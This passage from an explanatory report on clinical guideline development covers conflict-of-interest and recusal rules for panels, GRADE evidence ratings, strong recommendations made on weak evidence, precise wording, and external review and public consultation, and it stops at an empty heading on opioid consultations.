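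The rule on funders responds to cases like that of a guideline on severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The guideline's main funder, Eli Lilly, sold a drug for the condition and had relationships with many panel members. The panel and the company said the recommendations were based on high-quality randomized trials. Critics said the panel had undervalued other kinds of studies, which supported standard treatments, and had not addressed concerns about the drug's side effects. The Institute of Medicine does not say who was right, but notes that trust in the guideline was understandably low.

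Khabsa and colleagues found that 44% of guideline bodies accept external funding from any source and another 26% accept it from any source except industry. Xun and colleagues reviewed 28 manuals with a funding policy. Of these, 14 require a statement that the funder's views did not affect the recommendations, but only five limit the funder's authority over the work. Limiting the funder's role is more useful than requiring a statement, because a panel can write the statement whatever the funder did.

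### Recusal and a worked example

A recused member withdraws from the discussion of a recommendation, the vote on it, or both. Recusal usually applies by topic. For example, a diabetes panel member paid by a drug's manufacturer would withdraw when the panel considered that drug or its competitors, because a recommendation against a competitor also helps the manufacturer. The same member could still vote on advice about exercise.

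The 2008 policy of the American College of Cardiology Foundation and the American Heart Association allowed up to half of a panel to have industry relationships, but those members could not vote on relevant recommendations, and the chair had to be free of conflicts. Of the more recent policies that Khabsa and colleagues reviewed, 43% specified that people with conflicts should be excluded from discussions, and 43% specified that they should be excluded from votes.

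Suppose a 15-member panel is about to make a recommendation on a new drug. Five members, including the proposed chair, have consulting contracts with the drug's manufacturer. The guideline body has looked for replacements and found none.

| Rules | Sit on the panel | Speak about the drug | Vote on the drug | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine | All 15 | All 15 | All 15 | One of the ten without conflicts |
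| Network | All 15 | All 15, but the five leave before the panel settles direction and strength | The ten without conflicts | One of the ten, or the proposed chair if unavoidable, with one of the ten leading as co-chair |
| Heart organisations (2008) | All 15 | All 15 | The ten without conflicts | One of the ten without conflicts |

Under the American College of Physicians' system, the five consultants may speak but not vote if their conflicts are graded moderate. If the conflicts are graded high-level, only the other ten members take part.

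If all 15 members vote under a two-thirds rule like WHO's, the five consultants need the support of only five of the other ten members to pass a recommendation. Under the Network's principles, only the ten members without direct financial conflicts vote, and seven of them must agree. The difference is larger under an 80% rule like the bronchiolitis panel's, because the five consultants could then block a recommendation on their own.

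The guideline body has to decide in advance whether the voting threshold is a share of all panel members or only of those who can vote. If the rule still requires ten votes after the five consultants withdraw, the remaining ten members must all agree, so each of them has a veto. It makes more sense to count only the members who can vote, though the body should also set a quorum so that a handful of people can't decide for the whole panel.

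The Network's rule on voting is better than the Institute's. If a body has decided that five members' judgement is at significant risk, keeping them in the minority doesn't make their votes more reliable, and in a close decision those votes will determine the result. The Institute's rule on the chair is firmer, though, because it allows no exceptions. In the survey by Wolfkiel and colleagues, people who work on guidelines named conflict-of-interest management as one of the key areas of the Institute's standards they wanted revised.

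### Renewal and publication

A panel may work for a year or more, and members can acquire new interests in that time. The Network therefore wants members to update their declarations at every meeting. The Institute's report also advises continuing review, although its numbered standards leave it out. Of the 36 policies that Brems and colleagues studied, 19 required declarations throughout the work. Xun and colleagues reviewed manuals and found that those with a schedule for updates most commonly required them once a year. A yearly update could miss a contract signed a month before the vote.

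Publication allows readers to check how the body applied its rules. Only 28 of the 54 conflict policies in that review addressed publication, and six of those 28 required the guideline to report how the body had evaluated and managed conflicts. Without that information, a reader may learn that a member had consulted for a manufacturer but not whether the member voted on its drug.

*Reporting Conflicts of Interest and Funding in Healthcare Guidelines* (Xun, Estill and colleagues, 2024) presents RIGHT-COI&F, an extension of RIGHT, a general reporting checklist for guidelines. The extension has 18 items on conflicts of interest and nine on funding, according to The Publication Plan's *Are conflicts of interest reported transparently in healthcare guidelines?* Most items concern the guideline body's policy, such as which interests people must declare, how the body verifies declarations and how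 it decides what counts as a conflict. The others concern the individual guideline, including the interests its contributors declared, the money it received and the role of its funders. A body can meet the policy items once, in a standing document, and refer to it in each guideline.

Like AGREE II's items on editorial independence, the checklist deals with reporting. A guideline could satisfy every item by disclosing that most of its voting members were consultants to the manufacturer.

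### Declared and undisclosed payments

Financial conflicts are common among guideline authors. Lexchin cites a review of 37 studies covering 14,764 authors, 45% of whom had at least one conflict. The share in individual studies ranged from 6% to 100%. Eight of the studies reported the average payment per author, which ranged from $578 to $242,300. In ten studies that looked for undisclosed conflicts, 32% of authors had received industry payments without disclosing them.

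A Danish study, *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, examined 45 guidelines with 254 authors, 135 of whom had conflicts of interest. Most of these 135 were consultants, advisory board members or employees of companies. Only one guideline included a conflict-of-interest statement, which covered three of its four authors.

Authors who do make declarations often leave out payments. Another study that Lexchin cites checked the declarations of 270 American physicians against records of industry payments. The physicians had written 20 guidelines published in 2020. Of the 72 accurate declarations, 68 correctly reported no financial conflicts and only four disclosed one. A further 101 physicians, or 37%, had declared no conflicts but had received payments. Some of that money may have been for meals or for work unrelated to the guideline, so not all of them necessarily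 hid a conflict.

The United States makes such comparisons possible through Open Payments, a government database of transfers of value over $10 from drug and device companies to doctors. French and Portuguese law also requires companies to disclose payments. In most other countries with a database, an industry association runs it, and doctors can often refuse to be named. In the United Kingdom, an estimated 55% of transfers appear under an individual's name.

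Guideline bodies seldom use these records. Only 10% of the policies that Khabsa and colleagues reviewed describe any process for verifying declarations. Checking the declarations of a 15-member American panel against the records would not take long, and it would catch many omissions before the panel votes. It would still miss shares bought on the open market, payments from companies outside medicine and promises of future work, so a database can supplement declarations but can't replace them. French law also uses penalties to deter concealment. A person who conceals a relevant interest from the authorities responsible for guidelines can face up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000.

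### What disclosure alone fails to do

Even a complete and accurate declaration does not change a member's incentives. A member with a consulting contract still has it while weighing the evidence and voting, and readers see the declaration only after the recommendation has been written.

Readers also can't easily correct for a conflict of interest. Someone who learns that four panel members consulted for a manufacturer can't tell whether those members changed the recommendation, or by how much. To find out, they would have to review the evidence themselves, which a guideline is meant to spare them.

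Lexchin adds that disclosure may make advice worse. Advisers who expect listeners to discount what they say may exaggerate to compensate. Some may feel that disclosing a payment frees them to favour the company. Listeners may also trust an adviser more for having admitted a conflict. Lexchin is a long-standing critic of industry ties, and his article is a narrative review that takes these mechanisms from psychological research. In a guideline panel, unlike with a lone adviser, other members can challenge an exaggeration. The risk is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it in a panel.

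Publicity also doesn't reliably reduce the payments. In the first five years of Open Payments, total payments to doctors from the 20 highest-spending medical technology companies more than tripled. Between 2014 and 2018, the share of physicians receiving industry payments fell, but the total value held steady except in primary care. Lexchin found no evidence that the database had changed how doctors prescribe. Disclosure is still necessary, because a committee can't exclude or recuse someone whose interests it doesn't know about. But the kidney foundation's anaemia guideline had full disclosure, and most of its panel members still had ties to companies with a stake in its recommendations.

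### Evidence that conflicts affect recommendations

In 2011, Norris and colleagues found no empirical data on how conflicts affect guideline recommendations, apart from individual cases in which a guideline's advice suited its authors' financial interests. The best evidence now comes from the systematic review that also supplied the breast-screening estimate. Its journal version, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020), compared documents by whether their authors had financial conflicts. A relative risk above 1 means documents with conflicts recommended a drug or device more often.

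| Type of document | Studies | Documents | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 | 86 | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 | 629 | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) |
| Opinion pieces | 4 | 284 | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) |
| Narrative reviews | 4 | 457 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) |
| All four pooled | 13 | – | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) |

For guidelines alone, those with conflicts recommended the product an estimated 26% more often than those without. The interval runs from 7% less often to 69% more often, so the data are compatible with no effect. The review's estimate amounts to about one additional favourable recommendation in every nine guidelines with conflicts, compared with nine without.

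The pooled confidence interval excludes the null value, but the team had not planned that analysis in advance. It also combines guidelines with editorials, which are usually written without a systematic review or a panel to challenge the writer. All four separate estimates point in the same direction, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Confounding is harder to rule out. Nejstgaard and colleagues judged that 15 of their 21 studies had not dealt with it adequately, mostly because they compared documents on different drugs or patient groups. A company with an effective drug may hire more consultants, and panels may recommend the drug because it works. Payments and favourable recommendations would then be correlated even if the payments influenced nobody. An error in the other direction is also likely, because eleven studies relied only on authors' disclosures. They will have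 classed some authors with hidden payments as free of conflicts, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

The review's most precise result comes from 17,816 individual votes on committees that advise on drugs and devices. Members with financial conflicts were 14% more likely to vote for approval, with an interval from 7% to 21%. This bears directly on the difference between the Institute and the Network, though these committees were not guideline panels. If 60% of members without conflicts supported a drug, about 68% of those with conflicts would. At that rate, the conflicts of the five consultants in the worked example would add less than half a vote in favor on average. Barring them from voting would therefore change only close decisions, unless they had also persuaded others during the discussion.

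The data can't show where to set the limits. The association was no stronger in documents where most authors had conflicts than in those where a minority did, but this comparison used few data. None of the studies reported whether a chair with a conflict has more influence than an ordinary member. So the minority rule and the chair rule rest on reasoning about how groups work. Stricter rules may help. The US Food and Drug Administration tightened its conflict criteria for committee members in 2008, and the one study that covered only reports from that year onwards found a weaker association than the other three did.

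The American College of Chest Physicians tried a different arrangement for the ninth edition of its guideline on antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots. Methodologists without conflicts led the work, which was published in 2012. In each chapter, a methodologist was responsible for presenting the evidence and rating its quality, and clinical experts with conflicts could contribute within limits. The College showed that a panel can finish a large guideline under these rules. The ninth edition also had far fewer recommendations in the strongest grade than the eighth, from 2008, but the College had made its methods for judging evidence more demanding as well, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from limiting conflicts.

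### Experts with industry ties

Many specialists object that the best experts all have industry ties, because companies pay for many of the trials and want advice from the people who know most. The two heart organisations took roughly this view. They preferred the phrase "relationships with industry" to "conflict of interest", and argued that a document is stronger when the necessary experts can take part, provided they disclose their ties and the panel manages those ties properly.

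The prevalence figures only partly support the objection. If 45% of guideline authors have a financial conflict, more than half have no known financial conflict. The Danish study found that only two of 45 guidelines had no conflicted authors, but this reflects whom the societies chose, and they may not have looked for anyone else. A guideline body can widen its search to include people earlier in their careers or in neighbouring specialties.

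The usual reply to the objection is that experts can advise without voting. The panel mostly needs information from them, such as how investigators ran a trial or why patients stop taking a drug. They can provide it as consultants, reviewers or members who leave before the decision. The Canadian toolkit compares the panel to a judge in a construction dispute, who hears from engineers but doesn't need to be one. Weighing a drug's benefits against its harms requires some clinical understanding, but members can learn enough from a good evidence summary and from questioning the experts.

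This answers the objection as far as the vote is concerned, but advisers can still influence the panel through what they choose to mention. If all the advisers consult for the same manufacturer, the ten voting members may hear only one side. The Network's seventh principle addresses this by requiring a balance of opinion among the experts. The chest physicians went further by having a methodologist without conflicts prepare the summary that the panel worked from. A body that removes conflicted experts from the vote should both balance the opinions of its advisers and have a methodologist without conflicts prepare the panel's summary.

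The reply is weakest in small fields. For a rare disease, the few doctors who have treated many patients may all have worked on the manufacturer's trial, so nobody may be left to provide balance. Some may also refuse to help with a guideline if they can't vote on it. The Institute's exception for panels that cannot do their work otherwise seems reasonable here, but the guideline body should first show that it searched for people without conflicts, and it should report which members with conflicts voted on each recommendation.

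## Moving from evidence to a worded recommendation

Standards 4 to 6 of the Institute of Medicine cover how a panel develops a recommendation after the guideline body has settled who may vote. The panel frames a question, obtains a systematic review that addresses it, and rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. It then weighs benefits, harms, patients' values and costs, decides how strong its advice should be, and writes the recommendation that clinicians will read.

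Without fixed steps, panels tend to start from what they already believe. Raine and colleagues, whom the Institute of Medicine cites, compared clinical judgements in guideline groups with the research evidence and found that the two agreed 51% of the time. Members accepted evidence more readily when it matched current practice.

### Framing the question and finding the evidence

A well-formed question specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and the outcomes that matter, commonly abbreviated as PICO (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025). For example, one question in the World Health Organization's COVID-19 guideline concerned patients with severe or critical illness. The intervention was the anti-inflammatory drug baricitinib, the comparison was standard care without it, and the outcomes included death and the need for mechanical ventilation.

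The alternative in a recommendation should be something a clinician might do. Trials often compare a drug with a placebo, but clinicians don't choose between those two when treating a patient. Lima and colleagues give the example of septic shock in children, for which NICE recommended drugs that support the circulation but did not compare one with another. An international guideline for the same condition preferred adrenaline and noradrenaline to dopamine, which is more useful to a doctor who has to pick one.

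The outcomes a panel considers should matter to patients. Lima and colleagues suggest asking, for each outcome, whether a patient would accept a treatment's harms and burdens if nothing else improved. Blood oxygen fails this test because patients want to live longer or feel better, and a higher reading guarantees neither. Researchers measure such substitutes because the trials can be shorter and smaller. A panel that has only substitutes can use them, but it should name the outcome each one stands in for and state that the effect on that outcome is uncertain.

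Panels also leave out harms. The Intensive Care Society in Britain suggested draining secretions from the throats of ventilated patients to prevent pneumonia, without mentioning complications such as blocked airways.

Under standard 4, a panel that commissions a systematic review should confer with the reviewers about its scope, methods and results. The standard matters because panels that choose their own studies choose very different ones. Burgers and colleagues examined 15 guidelines on type 2 diabetes from 13 countries and found that only 18% of a guideline's citations matched those of any other guideline, and only 1% of citations appeared in six or more guidelines. The recommendations still largely agreed. Perhaps different studies supported the same conclusions, or the panels shared a view and cited whatever supported it. A documented search would help a reader tell which explanation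 is right.

### Rating certainty with GRADE

In 1979 a Canadian task force began grading evidence by study design alone, with randomized trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. The scheme was easy to use but ignored how well researchers had run a trial and how many patients it included. Many other systems followed. Atkins and colleagues compared six of the best known in 2004. The assessors agreed little about them and thought none was likely to distinguish clearly between the quality of evidence and the strength of a recommendation.

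GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) appeared the same year in response, and more than 110 organisations now endorse it. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) separates the certainty of evidence, rated high, moderate, low or very low, from the strength of a recommendation, rated strong or weak (also called conditional). According to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025), the guidance had become scattered across twenty years of papers and was partly out of date, so some of the method's developers published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in seven articles.

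Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials may provide clear evidence about deaths but poor evidence about quality of life. Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, while evidence from non-randomized studies starts with a low one because people who received a treatment may differ from those who did not in ways that statistical adjustment misses. Reviewers then change the rating for the reasons below.

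| Direction | Reason | What reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies, such as missing outcome data |
| Down | Inconsistency | Results that differ between studies without a good explanation |
| Down | Indirectness | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question |
| Down | Imprecision | A confidence interval wide enough to include importantly different effects |
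| Down | Publication bias | Signs that unfavourable studies never appeared |
| Up | Large effect | A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 (one level), or above 5 or below 0.2 (two levels) |
| Up | Dose-response | Effects that grow as the dose grows |

A serious concern usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one by two. Reviewers using the full version of GRADE can also raise a rating if any remaining differences between the groups would have made the effect look smaller than it is. The protocol for *Impact of low-dose aspirin on maternal haemoglobin levels during pregnancy* allows this.

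*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how to judge bias across a group of studies. Reviewers class each study as at low or high risk of bias. If the high-risk studies carry most of the weight in the pooled result, reviewers usually lower the rating. If the low-risk studies carry a substantial share, reviewers compare the two groups. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three low-risk trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by about one day, while six high-risk trials found about 4.4 days. The reviewers relied on the three low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers would have used all nine trials and still not lowered the rating, because the flaws would seem to have had little effect on the results.

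These rules leave room for judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews whose thresholds for classing a study as high-risk were one, two and three flaws. The right threshold may be impossible to establish, because nobody knows how often a flaw in method distorts a result.

Publication bias is harder still to judge, because reviewers can't see the missing studies. One team could measure it because antidepressant manufacturers had registered 74 trials with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. The journals therefore contained 48 apparently positive trials and three others. Where no such register exists, Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to suspect publication bias if all the studies are small and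 industry paid for most of them.

The rules allow a higher rating for observational studies when underlying differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result. In one review, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies placed on their fronts as for those placed on their backs, which would justify raising the rating by one level. A dose-response pattern needs more care. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but heavy smokers also drank more coffee, and smoking was the cause.

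Some harms can be assessed without a comparison group. A study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and bowel perforation in 0.85 per 1,000 within 30 days. These events are rare in any given month among people who haven't had the procedure, so the study provides high-certainty evidence about them.

GRADE gives readers a stated reason for each change in a rating, which another reviewer can dispute, but it doesn't ensure that two panels will reach the same rating. The Institute of Medicine reported in 2011 that GRADE's own developers had found very low agreement between raters on the quality of evidence, and that nobody had tested the system's validity.

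### From a difference in deaths to a recommendation

The World Health Organization's table for baricitinib shows how a panel can present trial results. The evidence came from four randomized trials with 10,815 patients. The drug reduced the odds of death by 17%. With standard care, 130 in every 1,000 patients died, so the odds were 130 to 870, or about 0.149. Reducing these by 17% gives about 0.124, which corresponds to 110 deaths per 1,000. The drug therefore prevented an estimated 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 30. Certainty was high for deaths but moderate for mechanical ventilation, because the ventilation estimate was imprecise.

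A panel needs the absolute difference because a percentage reduction alone doesn't show how many people benefit. Twenty fewer deaths per 1,000 means one death prevented for every 50 patients treated. If the drug also cut deaths by 17% in milder cases, where only 10 in 1,000 patients would die without it, it would prevent fewer than two deaths per 1,000, or one for about every 600 patients treated. Its side effects might be just as common in these patients, so the drug might be worth giving only to the sicker group.

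To get from the table to a recommendation, the panel asks how large a benefit would justify the drug's harms and burdens. If it decides that preventing five deaths per 1,000 is enough, the entire confidence interval lies above that threshold. Nearly all informed patients would then want the drug, and a strong recommendation is reasonable. If the panel instead requires at least 15, the best estimate still favours treatment, but the interval includes benefits that are too small, so a weak recommendation would fit better. These thresholds are illustrative. The panel can't get the real ones from the trials, because they depend on how people value the outcomes.

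High-certainty evidence does not always lead to a strong recommendation. Good trials show that anticoagulants prevent further clots in patients who have had a first spontaneous deep vein thrombosis. But the drugs can cause bleeding and require regular monitoring, and patients differ in their risk of bleeding and in how much they mind the inconvenience. The Institute of Medicine gives this as a case where strong evidence supports only a weak recommendation.

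*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) puts benefits, harms, certainty of the evidence and patients' values first when a panel takes an individual patient's perspective, and costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity second. A health system that pays for everyone's treatment may give costs more weight and reach a different recommendation from the same evidence.

Panels that have read the same studies can also disagree because their values differ. Three American bodies considered whether to screen healthy siblings of people with coeliac disease. One recommended screening, another concluded that the harms outweighed the benefits, and the third left the decision to doctors and patients. The Institute of Medicine thinks they probably disagreed about how to weigh a lower risk of lymphoma and better nutrition against a lifelong gluten-free diet and the distress of a diagnosis.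 Standard 5 requires a panel to explain how values affected its recommendation, so that readers with different priorities can see where to depart from it.

In a close call, a panel can either estimate what most patients would choose or advise clinicians to decide with each patient. The first approach uses the panel's knowledge, but panels can misjudge what patients want, and some patients will prefer the other option. The second allows for those differences but takes time that many clinicians don't have, and some patients find the choice overwhelming. The Institute accepts either approach if the panel explains its choice.

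A reader can check a panel's reasoning only if the panel shows its evidence. In 2020 the European Society of Paediatric and Neonatal Intensive Care published a guideline on bedside ultrasound for critically ill newborns and children. The panel listed GRADE, AGREE and the RAND method among its methods and rated the evidence for 28 of its 39 recommendations as moderate. But Lima and colleagues found that the guideline did not present or discuss that evidence. It cited only seven randomized trials, all on using ultrasound to place catheters in large veins, which provided no evidence on its other uses. The ratings for those uses may have had another sound basis, but readers cannot check it. The rigour domain of AGREE II includes items on this link between evidence and recommendations.

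### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

A strong recommendation tells clinicians that they can usually act without a long discussion of the alternatives. A panel that is unsure what a treatment does seldom has grounds to be sure that the benefits outweigh the harms. Lima and colleagues therefore treat a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence as a warning sign. GRADE allows such a recommendation in five situations. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) and *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) give clinical examples of these situations.

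| Situation | Strong recommendation that GRADE allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is life-threatening and the treatment may help. | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established. | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs |
| Two options seem equally effective on weak evidence, and one is clearly safer or cheaper. | For the safer or cheaper option | Antibiotics instead of radiation or stomach surgery for a lymphoma linked to *H. pylori* bacteria |
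| Good evidence shows that two options work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is riskier or costlier. | Against the riskier or costlier option | Avoiding certain newer anticoagulants in pregnancy |
| The benefit is modest or uncertain and the treatment might cause catastrophic harm. | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer, whose cancer it might spread |

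MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline-writing software, describes these as situations in which the panel would have little regret if later research proved the recommendation wrong. This test is useful for the fifth situation, because wrongly advising against a drug with a modest benefit deprives patients of that benefit, whereas wrongly recommending it may cause a disaster.

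The exceptions cover few of the strong recommendations that two major American guideline programmes made on weak evidence. Yao and colleagues examined 12 guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, and 69 from the American Society of Clinical Oncology. These contained 354 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence, and 66 of them (19%) fitted one of the five exceptions. Both programmes use their own grading systems and had not adopted the rules Yao and colleagues applied, but they define a strong recommendation much as GRADE does.

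In the same study, when the evidence was weak, the odds of an unjustified strong recommendation were about 2.5 times as high among recommendations the bodies called consensus-based as among those they called evidence-based. Of the heart organisations' 115 strong consensus-based recommendations on weak evidence, 113 favoured an intervention. Most of GRADE's exceptions are for recommendations against an intervention, to protect patients from possible harm.

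Chong and colleagues studied Irish national guidelines that used GRADE and found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations had low-certainty, very low-certainty or no evidence behind them. However, half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, and most of the 96 recommendations that had some evidence fitted an exception that allows a strong recommendation despite low certainty, usually the one for life-threatening conditions. No guideline said which exception it was using, so the researchers had to work it out themselves. In *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations*, a review of guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine, only 19 of 504 such recommendations fitted an exception, compared with 91 of 104 in guidelines that used GRADE.

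Panels have reasons to overstate the strength of their recommendations. Chong and colleagues cite earlier research in which panel members doubted the value of weak recommendations, feared that people would ignore them, or wanted to meet the needs of health ministries. The fear of being ignored has some basis, since countries adopted the World Health Organization's strong recommendations more often than its weak ones. But if panels call advice strong to get it adopted, clinicians can no longer tell well-supported advice from the rest. A panel that relies on an exception should name it in a sentence beside the recommendation.

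### Good practice statements

Not every unjustified strong recommendation is dangerous. For example, Yao and colleagues counted one that advised doctors to calculate a patient's individual risk before a heart valve procedure and discuss it with the patient. Few people would object to this or want a trial that withheld it from half the patients.

GRADE has a separate category for such advice, called the good practice statement. It recommends an action whose benefits so obviously outweigh its harms that formally rating the evidence would waste the panel's time. Plenty of indirect evidence usually exists, but nobody needs to collect it. *Best Practice Guideline Development Methods*, which describes how an Ontario nurses' association writes guidelines, explains that these statements carry no rating and that clinicians are meant to read them as strong recommendations.

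That makes the category tempting, because a panel can give advice the force of a strong recommendation without a systematic review. *Inhospital coagulation management and fluid replacement therapy*, a 2025 update of a German-style graded trauma guideline, used good practice points where its panel found no eligible evidence but considered the topic too important to leave out. This nearly reverses the original purpose of GRADE's category, which is for actions too obvious to need a review. An important question without good studies often has no obvious answer.

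The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also used the category broadly in *Antiretroviral Postexposure Prophylaxis After Sexual, Injection Drug Use, or Other Nonoccupational Exposure* (2025), its guideline on drugs that prevent HIV infection after a possible exposure. CDC classed recommendations as good practice statements when no systematic review had informed them. These statements included advice carried over from earlier guidelines and new advice based on indirect data about how the drugs behave in the body. CDC cited GRADE's criteria and weighed benefits and harms, but informed people could reasonably disagree about conclusions drawn from the indirect data.

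Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, argues that panels both overuse and underuse good practice statements, partly because the guidance was unclear and partly because the label covers many different kinds of statement. She proposes a new classification. The GRADE working group kept the label but tightened its use. In the group's update, *GRADE Guidance*, Dewidar, Akl and colleagues (2026) sort the statements by whether they rest on ethics and human rights, on basic principles and procedures of care, or on well-established scientific findings. Under the update, panels should still work through five screening questions from the original guidance, and should now also consider the consequences of implementing a statement.

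The last of the three groups seems the most open to abuse, because a panel can easily mistake its own firm opinion for established science. The panel can check for this by asking whether any sensible clinician would defend the opposite. If one would, the panel should commission a review and rate the evidence.

### Wording that can be checked

Standard 6 requires a recommendation to state exactly what action to take and in what circumstances. Strong recommendations must also be worded so that an outsider can check whether clinicians complied. But when Hussain and colleagues sampled nearly 1,300 recommendations from the National Guideline Clearinghouse, they found that 31.6% did not describe an action that anyone could carry out, and more than half gave no indication of strength.

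The Institute of Medicine's example of a vague recommendation is that patients "should be offered the intervention if clinically appropriate". Doctors can claim to comply with this whether they offer the intervention to everyone or to nobody. A guideline that AI developers should test their models "where appropriate" would be just as vague. By contrast, the Australian and New Zealand stroke guidelines make a strong recommendation that all stroke patients should receive care in a stroke unit with an interdisciplinary team. A hospital can report what share of its stroke patients received that care.

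A fairly precise recommendation can still contain a part that nobody can audit. The same stroke guidelines advise giving eligible patients a clot-dissolving drug as early as possible and within 4.5 hours of a stroke. An auditor can check the 4.5 hours from the records, but "as early as possible" can't be checked without a time limit of its own.

Clear wording probably changes what clinicians do. Grol and colleagues found that Dutch general practitioners followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35% of the time. Vague recommendations may concern harder decisions, which would explain part of the gap. But in an experiment with written cases of back pain, specific guidelines led doctors to order more appropriate nerve and muscle tests, and fewer inappropriate ones, than vague guidelines did.

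The verb in a recommendation should convey the recommendation's strength. Under GRADE's convention, "we recommend" or "clinicians should" introduces a strong recommendation, and "we suggest" or "clinicians might" introduces a weak one. Other bodies use the same words differently. In the trauma guideline, the strongest grade is an instruction to "use" a treatment, and "should use" marks the grade below it. A clinician who reads both could easily mistake one strength for another, so each guideline needs to define its wording and state the grade beside every recommendation.

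Standard 6.2 rightly covers only strong recommendations. A hospital that measured how many patients received a weakly recommended treatment would penalise doctors whose patients had sensibly refused it. *Interpretation of GRADE Recommendations*, a table from the GRADE handbook, suggests measuring instead whether clinicians adequately considered the options.

Panels can also be more precise than their evidence allows. Research had found cervical smears effective at intervals of one to three years but had not shown that any interval in that range was better than another. If a panel picks two years because auditors and programmers want a single number, a doctor who screens every three years may face a charge of negligence that the research doesn't support. "At least every three years" would be as easy to check and would match the evidence.

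## External review, the public record and updating

When a panel finishes drafting its recommendations, only its own members have checked them. Outsiders can find studies the panel missed, question its reasoning or point out recommendations that a hospital could not follow. The Institute of Medicine's Standard 7 covers how the panel gets and answers such criticism.

### Inviting reviewers

*Developing clinical practice guidelines* divides external review into invited peer review, for which the guideline body picks people it expects to be useful, and public consultation, in which anyone may comment.

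The Institute of Medicine suggests that external reviewers include the investigators behind the key studies, who may also know of trials whose results are due soon, along with panels that have written on the same topic, patient and community groups, health plans and manufacturers. The list deliberately includes people and industries likely to object. A manufacturer that has no vote can still correct a mistake about its own drug, and a hospital administrator can warn that a recommendation needs more specialists than the country has.

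The panel should ask reviewers to check whether the evidence is complete, the reasoning holds, and clinicians could carry out the advice. It should then judge their comments by the same rules it used for the draft. If it required randomized trials for a recommendation, it should not change that recommendation because an eminent specialist objects or a reviewer cites many observational studies.

Some guideline bodies find reviewers by asking panel members for names. Members will tend to suggest colleagues who agree with them, which makes a friendly review more likely. Other bodies treat approval by their own board as external review. *Patient involvement in guidelines is poor five years after institute of medicine standards*, a review of guideline methods, counted external review only if the body had asked people outside the project for criticism before publication. It did not count board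 approval or a journal's editorial review. A body could go further and ask organisations that disagreed with its last guideline to nominate reviewers.

Under standard 7.2, the guideline body keeps the authorship of each review confidential unless the reviewer agrees otherwise. The likely reason is to encourage candour, since a young specialist may not criticise a draft frankly if its authors could later judge her grant application. The National Academies also said they wanted candid criticism of the 2011 report. They named its 14 reviewers, who included employees of Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer, but kept the comments confidential to protect the panel's deliberations.

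Confidentiality also hides reviewers' interests, and standard 7.2 extends it to organisations as well as individuals. A trade association has less to fear from being named than a young specialist does, and readers have more reason to know what it said. It would be better to name organisations and their funders, and to identify individuals only by type, such as patient, surgeon or company employee.

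### Public comment and the comment log

Standard 7.4 requires the guideline body to show the public a draft during external review or immediately afterwards. Posting it on a website open only to a society's members does not meet this requirement. *Study protocol for developing deprescribing clinical practice guidelines*, which concerns stopping unnecessary medicines, commits its authors to at least 30 days of consultation, advertised in newspapers and on social media, and to a public report of the resulting changes. A document with security-sensitive content would need a more restricted review.

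The Institute suggests that the panel keep a table of every comment, what it changed in response, and why. *Public consultation changes guidance on the use of health‐care interventions* (Campbell, Tabiri‐Essuman and colleagues, 2016) describes how NICE does this for its guidance on new surgical and similar procedures. The draft stays on NICE's website for four weeks. Staff divide each response by section of the guidance, number the parts, remove the respondent's name and add an analyst's commentary. A committee member from outside the specialty then leads the 25-member committee through the comments, and the committee decides whether to change anything. If it makes a significant change, NICE usually consults again.

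A log is of little use if the panel leaves comments unanswered. NICE's *Chronic Fatigue Syndrome/Myalgic Encephalomyelitis Consultation Table*, from a 2006 consultation, warns readers not to take the lack of a direct response as agreement. A commenter who got no reply could not tell whether the panel had rejected the point or overlooked it. The form in NICE's 2018 *Consultation on draft scope* is better because it lists the organisation, page, line and comment, and instructs the guideline's authors to respond to each comment. Even so, a reply could thank the commenter without giving a reason.

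Individuals still got less of a response than organisations. When NICE consulted on the new draft in 2020, it said it would consider individuals' comments but would not answer or publish them, and it encouraged people to send their views through a registered organisation. This saves staff time, but a patient who disagrees with the main charities can't find out how NICE dealt with her comment.

### The opioid consultations

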